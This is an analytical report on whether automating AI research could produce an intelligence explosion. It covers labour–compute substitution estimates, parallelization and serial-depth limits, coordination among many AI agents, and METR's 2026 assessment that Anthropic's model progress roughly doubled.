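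The two results imply very different conditions for an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

Compute also matters at σ = 1, where it does not cap the gain. The condition then requires r times labour's weight to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, put compute's weight at about two thirds, which leaves about one third for labour, so r would have to exceed about 3. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9.

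### How far to trust the two results

The assumed ratio of research to training compute is the weakest part of the data. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run never changes. The frontier-experiment version therefore estimates the effect of an input that is constant by assumption, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the result could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the close fit to the data (an R² of 0.98). The fit is therefore little reason to prefer this version.

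The ratio is probably far too low, given the estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent around $1 billion in 2024 alone. An error of constant size would not affect σ, because it would only shift the line up or down. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

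The assumption that companies chose the cheapest mix is also doubtful. A company that doubles its staff every year may be unable to hire as many good people as it wants, whatever it offers to pay. The model treats all workers as equally skilled, so it cannot show whether better researchers would need fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other ways of calculating prices. The frontier-experiment version always gave a σ near or below zero. The total-compute version usually gave a σ well above 1, but it fell to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated compute prices. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, though this estimate is only about one standard error below 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap the speed-up at about 300 times.

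Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right. They note that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate a great deal, which should not have happened if the total-compute version were correct. But the total-compute version has better data. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### Whether useful experiments have to grow with the models

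Much of the dispute thus depends on whether small experiments remain informative as frontier models grow. If they do, researchers can replace large experiments with better planning and more small ones. But if useful experiments have to grow in step with the models, each one will need more and more chips.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether small experiments can predict results for larger models as mixed. Researchers have long been able to extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve those extrapolations. But some techniques don't help small models. For example, training on human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2, so a company testing it only on models of that size could have rejected one of its most useful methods.

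Forethought argues from history that frontier-scale experiments cannot be essential to software progress. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet software progress did not slow. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a single company can increase its training and experiment budgets together. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can also raise its experiment budget a hundredfold and run as many tests of the same relative size as before.

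A company short of compute could also stop enlarging its models and aim for the best possible model at a fixed size. Experiments that use little compute would then stay close to that size, but the company would give up the gains from scale. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a company that went back to models with a thousandth of the training compute would need about six years of software progress to recover what it gave up.

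Even then, the company might not recover it all. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, improving efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case they describe, an algorithm helps only once there is enough training compute to exploit it. A fixed stock of chips would then limit progress even if researchers could find every new algorithm without running any experiments.

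### Running the formula backwards

The simple formula also gives absurd answers when applied to the past. If today's AI researchers had only an abacus, assumed their inputs were in balance and set ρ at −0.4, they would conclude that unlimited computing power could make their research at most six times as fast. A lone researcher with a modern data centre could draw the same wrong conclusion about hiring colleagues.

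Forethought's starting point is easier to defend than theirs. AI companies now pay a great deal for both researchers and chips, so neither seems nearly worthless at the margin. In the abacus world, by contrast, everyone would know that compute was the limit.

The history of AI research is stronger evidence that labour can substitute for compute more easily than this. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown at least ten-million-fold, while the number of researchers has grown perhaps a thousandfold. Suppose the two are in balance today and ρ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is −0.4. Compute would then have been ten thousand times scarcer relative to labour in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1.5%. Low substitution also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute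 as it gets cheaper, but they haven't.

The frontier-experiment version avoids both difficulties. The number of frontier experiments a company can afford has not grown ten-million-fold and may have fallen, so it has stayed much closer to balance with labour. Companies would also have to keep spending more on compute just to run the same number. History is therefore evidence against a low cap if all compute is equally useful, but much weaker evidence if only large experiments are useful.

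### The slow corporation

A thought experiment meant to avoid relying on the formula compares three imaginary companies. Each has the same total chip time, equal to one Nvidia H100 running for 10 million years, but they have very different amounts of labour.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 800, of median ability | 4,000, of mixed ability | 200,000, as good as the world's best 100 |
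| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a real one with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year feels like 50 to them. The slow company seems badly handicapped, since the normal company could probably match the slow company's week of progress in a tenth of a year or less. The argument is that if losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much. The argument's author guessed a 20-fold speedup.

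The comparison makes it hard to claim that labour hardly matters. But when inputs are complements, a shortage of labour slows research far more than an abundance speeds it up, which is the result presented as odd in the argument. With ρ at −0.4 and the normal company in balance, the slow company's 250-fold disadvantage in labour would make it 57 times slower, while the automated company's 2,500-fold advantage would make it only 5 times faster.

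The argument's defenders reply that it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly the level human researchers have reached. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly could make the same claim about their own level, and they would be wrong. But such beings would have more chips than they could use, whereas researchers at real AI companies keep asking for more. A company also tends to adjust its staff and chips until each is worth its price, so it would be no great coincidence if today's companies were near the point where adding only one of them starts to help less.

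Another objection is that the slow company is worse off than it needs to be. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher and cannot finish an ordinary training run in a week. If AI research had developed under those conditions, researchers would probably have automated more of their testing and found ways to spread each run over more chips. Some of the handicap therefore comes from the sudden change, and nobody knows how much would remain after decades of adaptation. An automated company would at first have the reverse problem, because its methods would have been designed for scarce labour.

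### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about a similar scenario with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that a company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but worked 30 times as fast, providing 900 times the labour. In the scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had extra chips to run the copies.

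Each researcher first considered a past project that had taken at least a month, then estimated how quickly the company would make several years' worth of ordinary progress. They also estimated the gains from particular improvements, such as running experiments at smaller scale whenever possible. The table converts their answers into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Gain from smaller experiments |
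|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | more than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 times over a decade's worth of progress | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 times over a decade's worth of progress | 15–20% |

Most of the researchers named the time and compute that experiments take as the main constraint, and one said that a lack of chips was already delaying experiments. They disagreed widely about how much this constraint would slow an automated company. The researcher who expected least from smaller experiments gave the lowest overall estimate, and the one who expected experiments to run ten times faster gave the highest. Only the fourth researcher expected the speed-up to fade, as it would if easy gains ran out, while the first and fifth expected it to grow.

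These answers do not establish the size of the cap. With equal weights, 900 times the labour makes research twice as fast if ρ is about −1, where the cap is 2 times, and 20 times as fast if ρ is about −0.07, where the cap is roughly 20,000 times. Forethought also found the researchers through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

### When better software also makes experiments cheaper

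So far the number of experiments has been fixed by the number of chips. An alternative model, also with a constant stock of chips, drops that assumption and rejects the production function as well. In this model, better software makes both experiments and AI researchers more productive. Suppose that 1% better software lets the same chips run g% more experiments and makes AI researchers h% more productive. If the elasticities of progress with respect to compute and labour are κ and λ, progress accelerates when

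κg + λh > β

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The argument for this approach is that the production function describes a single moment, while an explosion depends on how accumulated ideas change productivity over time. That is not a decisive reason to abandon the function, since Whitfill and Wu put it inside an equation for progress over time. The alternative also multiplies compute and labour together, which is the σ = 1 case, so it has no cap to begin with.

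Its treatment of experiments matters more, and it also applies to the original production function. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ. An explosion then requires only that r exceed 1, even if labour cannot replace experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu's condition is stricter because they assume that better software lets a company run more AI researchers but not more experiments.

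Better software may reduce the compute needed for experiments and for AI researchers at different rates, because experiments mostly involve training models, while using AI researchers only involves running them. If the two inputs are complements, the one that improves more slowly limits progress. And if experiments have to keep up with frontier models, better software won't let a company run more of them on the same chips. A given experiment will need less compute, but the frontier run will also become more powerful, so matching it will take as large a share of the chips as before. A company could avoid this only by holding its frontier models at a fixed level of ability for a while and using the compute it saves to run more experiments.

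The value of h is probably the hardest to estimate. In most fields, discoveries do not make researchers more capable, so there is no historical precedent to measure it against.

### The experiment that would settle σ

Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compares their progress. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the company data, where wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together. The trial would be expensive, but less so if AI researchers supplied the extra labour.

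AI labour would also allow much larger differences in size between teams, which the test needs. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour speeds up research 3.2 times if there is no cap and 2.8 times if the cap is 32. Research results vary too much for a trial of ordinary size to tell these apart. A thousand times the labour speeds up research 32 times without the cap and 10 times with it.

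Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help set the weights but reveal little about the cap. Doubling labour speeds up research by 41% with no cap and by 40% with a cap of 32, a difference too small for any manager to judge.

The trial would also need to test whether small experiments are enough. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, and separately testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A company could combine the two by testing each team's best ideas in training runs far larger than any team's compute budget allowed. If ideas from teams with little compute and abundant AI labour did as well in these runs as ideas from teams with large budgets, labour would have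 replaced large experiments. If their advantage vanished in the large runs, the frontier-experiment version would be closer to the truth. The teams would need months to adapt their methods to so much labour, or the trial would understate σ. The final comparison would also take frontier amounts of compute, so only a handful of companies could run it.

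## Steps that cannot be hurried by adding researchers

Some research steps cannot start until others have finished, so even a company with more chips and AI researchers than it could use would have to wait for some results. The parallelization limit is the most research effort a company can usefully apply at once with current tools. Effort beyond that limit adds nothing until the tools improve.

If a project consists of four week-long experiments, and each result determines the next experiment, a thousand researchers would need four weeks to finish it, the same as one researcher. A company with plenty of chips could sometimes finish sooner by running all the possible experiments at once. If each result led to one of ten follow-ups, and someone could list all ten in advance, the company could finish in a week, but it would have to run 1,111 experiments instead of four.

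This limit differs from three other things that slow research. Duplicated effort, which the exponent λ measures, makes extra researchers less useful but never useless. If λ = 0.5, ten times the researchers always make progress 3.2 times as fast, whether the team grows from ten to a hundred or from a million to ten million. At a parallelization limit, the gain from a larger team falls to nothing. As ideas get harder to find (β), progress slows from one year to the next, even for a lone researcher who never repeats anyone's work. A shortage of compute ends when more chips arrive, but the four-week project still takes four weeks unless someone can list the follow-ups.

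### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models of research omit this limit. In the law of progress, the speed of progress is proportional to R^λ, so enough research effort can produce any speed at any moment. If λ = 0.5, the formula implies that a company could make a year's progress in ten minutes by hiring about 2.8 billion times as many researchers.

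Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose engineers want to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools can raise this limit on the speed of improvement. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might later let them rebuild the whole factory quickly.

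Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked the standard models only against growth of a few percent a year, which is another reason to distrust the models when growth is extremely fast.

Trammell proposes adding another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers the means of dividing research into different useful tasks, doing them at the same time and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. Effective research then equals whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the amount that people and AI systems can coordinate. The simplest way to write this is

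effective research = min(R, P)

where R is the raw input and P is the most that current parallelization technology can use. Trammell thinks R has usually been the smaller of the two. Automating AI R&D could increase it so fast that P becomes the smaller.

The consequences depend on how fast parallelization technology, P, improves. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, an explosion happens whenever the older models predict one. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. The limit can't produce an explosion that the older models rule out.

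Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. They calculate that, with no other bottleneck, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If the parallelization limit instead binds from the start, and each 1% improvement in software raises that limit by φ%, progress accelerates only if λφ exceeds β.

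| Rise in the limit per 1% of better software (φ) | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.9% | 84% | 25 months |
| 0.8% | 93% | 55 months |
| 0.7% | 102% | never |

Small differences in φ matter a great deal, but there is no good estimate of it. The value of λ is also uncertain. Tadepalli assumes that it is at most 1, but it would be above 1 if researchers helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work.

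### Training runs and other waits

One source of the limit in AI research is what Trammell calls serial depth. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Beam's four-week main run could have finished in an hour on about 4.1 million chips if the work divided perfectly, but the steps have to happen in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes technical advances, such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues more generally that some problems, including simulating certain physical systems, are inherently sequential, so more parallel computing cannot solve them faster.

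Trammell considers whether a company with enough chips could skip the wait by trying every possible model and keeping the best. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

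Chan and colleagues describe two possible ways around the longest training runs, which take three months or more. A company can keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again, or it can use more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. More efficient training doesn't shorten the wait if the company uses the gain to train a more ambitious model for the same three months. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such waits could hold back progress.

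*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines how a minimum "generation time", Ord's term for the time from one AI system to its improved successor, would affect an intelligence explosion. Progress can become infinite by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. But a fixed generation time still allows growth faster than exponential, since each generation can bring a larger jump than the last.

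He illustrates the mathematics with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, speed would eventually grow 4,096-fold a year. With a minimum of three months, it would eventually grow 16-fold a year. Any minimum rules out infinite speed, but a short enough one would make little noticeable difference.

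Some improvements don't require training a new model. Ord's list of feedback loops includes AI systems that fine-tune themselves or change the software around them, and a company could probably repeat such changes much more often than it could train new models. It is unclear how much these changes could improve a system without a newly trained underlying model. Checking them also takes time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that developers may struggle to evaluate one round of changes before those changes enable the next. If so, they would have to wait or build on unchecked results.

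Separate experiments are much easier to run in parallel. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent at Meta that uses eight chips to run about eight times as many experiments as it could on one. In 30 machine-learning competitions, it ranked above an average of 81.5% of entrants after one day and 83.1% after three. The two extra days improved its rank by only 1.6 percentage points, although each further point is harder to gain near the top.

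Parallel work can also save time in physical experiments. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes AI agents that each controlled a robot and tested a different way of training it. Increasing the number of agents and robots together greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that usually worked.

### Coordination among very many agents

Trammell also attributes the limit to coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and put the pieces together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, to teams of people and AI. Under this rule, the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion.

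AI agents should avoid much of this burden. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Agents also don't have to talk in pairs. Those in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system communicate only through a central database. Trammell therefore expects the switch from people to AI to bring a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. That number would still have a limit. If each of a million agents added one result a day to a shared database, no agent could read them all, and something would have to select the results relevant to each agent.

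The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes them less useful. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c, the average judgement of n copies is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent researchers. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and a million are worth ten. Research involves much more than averaging judgements, so this only illustrates the problem. Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can alter neural networks far more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

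Letting agents read one another's work can make them even more alike. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, review earlier experiments and conclude that communication spreads improvements, which helps over a long project, but makes proposals more similar as soon as agents see one another's full solutions. On short projects with equal compute, teams often fail to beat a strong single agent.

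Dividing up the work helps. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents whose task was to speed up programs for AI chips. When agents shared their results and had specialised roles, their programs took 1.9–27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently. Their programs also outperformed those of agents that shared results without specialising, by 1.3–33.9%, in all seven comparisons. Better organisation can therefore raise the useful size of a team, but these experiments do not show by how much.

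### The price of finishing sooner

Long before AI, economists studied a similar problem, which was how much more it costs to finish a research project early. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) considers projects with many possible approaches, each unlikely to work. For example, Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. In Scherer's basic model, every approach has the same cost and chance of success, takes one period to try, and makes the others unnecessary if it works.

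If ten approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%. The table applies Scherer's formulas to four ways of scheduling the ten approaches.

| Schedule | Expected cost, in approaches | Expected time, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two at a time | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Five at a time | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| All ten at once | 10 | 1 |

Saving time gets more expensive as the company tries more approaches at once. Going from one at a time to two saves about two periods, and the company pays for half an approach more on average. Going from five to ten saves only a third of a period, and the company pays for 3.4 more approaches, because it funds many attempts that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. Once all ten run together, spending more cannot bring the time below one period.

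The extra cost of hurrying also depends on how sure the company wants to be of success. Scherer calculated that running every approach at once costs about 1.4 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods if the company wants a 50% chance of success, and about 4.3 times as much if it wants a 99% chance. The real difference is probably larger, because researchers usually learn from one approach how to choose the next, which they can't do when everything starts together. Abundant AI researchers would make it cheaper to prepare many approaches at once, but each would still need its own chips.

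Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) looked for the same pattern in real projects. They drew curves relating time to cost for 29 new products, then studied what determined the elasticity of cost with respect to time.

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call the penalty for haste "time compression diseconomies". In research, this means spending at a given rate for two years adds more to a company's know-how than spending at twice the rate for one year. They compare it to a business degree, where students who cram a two-year course into one year learn less, even with twice as much of everything except time. They cite earlier studies by Scherer and Mansfield as evidence that industrial research follows this pattern.

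*Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) uses a simulation to show how the penalty for rushing work depends on the length of each work cycle and on how much an organisation can absorb at once. In AI research, these correspond roughly to the time it takes to train a model and to coordination. New copies of an AI system do not each need to be taught, so the part of the penalty that comes from teaching people may largely disappear, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

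None of this shows how much more it costs to do AI research faster. Scherer called this trade-off exceptionally difficult to measure because companies can seldom repeat a project under controlled conditions. AI agents make repeating a project much easier, since a company can set identical copies to work on the same problem as often as it likes.

### Growing populations of agents on one problem

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, then measure how far that point shifts with better coordination tools. Trammell also suggests studying whether past improvements to such a model work independently or only in combination.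 Different teams could have found independent improvements at the same time, but researchers probably had to find interdependent ones in sequence.

It is hard to separate the parallelization limit from everything else that slows research. An experiment could compare populations of AI agents of different sizes, giving each agent its own chips so that compute does not run short. It could time each population from the same starting point to the same score, so that they all face equally hard ideas. If duplicated work were then the only problem, each tenfold increase in agents would divide the time by the same factor. If there were also a parallelization limit, that factor would shrink towards 1 as agents were added.

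The closest result so far comes from Tan and colleagues, though they used only four agents and held total spending fixed rather than time. They compared one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that shared its solutions and periodically deleted all but the best. Each arrangement attempted each task three times, and the table gives the averages.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that shares and erases |
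|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, in thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated chip, in steps (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Optimisation problem, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model, prediction error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

On the language model task, the closest to Trammell's proposal, four separate agents did no better than one, but this isn't evidence of a parallelization limit. The four together had the same budget as the single agent, so each could spend only about a quarter as much. If they worked at the same rate as the single agent, they reached the same result in about a quarter of the time, at no extra cost. On the other three tasks, they got better results for the same money, which is the opposite of a time compression diseconomy.

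Part of the explanation is that the single agent wasted much of its budget. In the chip-code task, 532 of its 763 completed turns produced no new solution and used two thirds of the money. Tan and colleagues found that agents make smaller changes and reason less about each one as the record of their past attempts grows. On the programming contest, a stalled team improved by 1.4% when it continued with its full history. When it started afresh from its best solution, it improved by 9.2% and spent less. A single agent also gained more by starting afresh, 4.5% against 1.6%, so the stall came partly from how agents use their own history, not from working in parallel. The results varied widely between attempts, and the team's larger gain could be due to chance.

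Four agents are also far too few to show where a limit for thousands or millions might lie. Even a much larger experiment would mainly test coordination, because each training run in the language-model task lasts only five minutes. To learn how much serial depth matters, researchers would need to use experiments that take days or weeks and give the agents time to learn from several rounds of them.

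## What was measured inside AI companies in 2026

Experiments that long would tie up many of a leading company's chips. The 2026 evidence from such companies is cruder. It consists of counts of code and experiments, staff surveys and benchmark scores, and it mostly describes ordinary work. OpenAI and Anthropic each released figures of this kind, and METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data.

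### From AI's share of the work to the pace of capability

Reports on AI R&D automation often confuse four quantities: AI's share of the work, researchers' output, the pace of software progress and the pace of overall capability progress. A large rise in AI's share of the work usually brings a smaller rise in researchers' output, a still smaller one in the pace of software progress, and the smallest in the pace of overall capability progress.

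Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code and people write the rest at their old speed, so coding goes five times as fast. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, the researcher's output rises to about 1.7 times its old level, by Amdahl's law. Software progress speeds up by less because experiments still need chips. It goes about 1.3 times as fast if labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1. Overall capability also depends on training compute. If software normally supplies half the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, capability improves only about 1.15 times as fast.

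There are exceptions. An AI system that found one excellent idea could speed up software progress while doing little of the work.

AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May, but completed only 26% of the company's R&D work without close supervision in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation covers AI's share of the work, not how fast the models would improve, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

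Researchers' output is hard to define, let alone measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which AI gives a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if a company would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving that much help.

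People report larger gains from AI when the question is looser. In an AI usage survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The difference makes sense if people spend some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR also found tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

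### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's design. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They did not try the unreleased models.

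*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic provided free access to its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

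The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the measured acceleration was not real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the wider comparison misleading.

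METR also drew on interviews and on data it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important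 parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing, so the 80% is a guess that outsiders cannot check. Even with the full data, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

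Anthropic had reached a similar figure itself. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just below 2, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Both estimates rest on the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

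A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the change. METR compared recent progress with a nineteen-month average, which is an easier test. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

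### Other explanations for a steeper trend

AI capabilities can improve faster without AI doing any research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method, and the acceleration that follows such a discovery may end once the easy gains are gone.

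The size of one model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, may also explain the jump. Mythos Preview scored well above the company's trend, and much of the debate in spring 2026 concerned it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since leaked information described a new tier of larger models. In that case, the jump would be temporary.

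METR had better evidence on this point than outside analysts because it saw Anthropic's data on training compute. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. But the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely.

The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned the scale. Anthropic calculates its own index and may tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally than to the ones Epoch AI runs. Naam therefore rescaled Mythos Preview's score, using a Claude Opus model as the reference point.

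Rescaling can shrink Mythos Preview's lead over other companies' models, but it affects METR's result much less. Adding a constant to every Anthropic score would not change the trend's slope. Stretching the scale would multiply the earlier and later slopes by the same factor, so their ratio would still be 1.9. The objection explains the acceleration only if the gap between Anthropic's scores and independent ones has widened since October 2025. The estimate is lower when all developers are included, which leaves that possible. Independent tests of each model would help, but outsiders can't test the unreleased ones.

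Lambert's argument that agents are good at improving a single measure is harder to answer. An index of benchmark scores is such a measure, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. If AI mainly helps with work that a computer can score, the index could rise twice as fast while abilities that no benchmark captures improved at their old pace. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models already solve most of the tasks), so the index becomes less reliable just where progress is supposed to be accelerating.

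The index can also miss progress that matters for research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased system called Model 2, which was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother with many general skills. If so, a company that optimised its models for research would get more help from them than the index suggests.

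METR's expectations probably do not explain its finding. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer of the field, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a labour uplift of a factor of about ten. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

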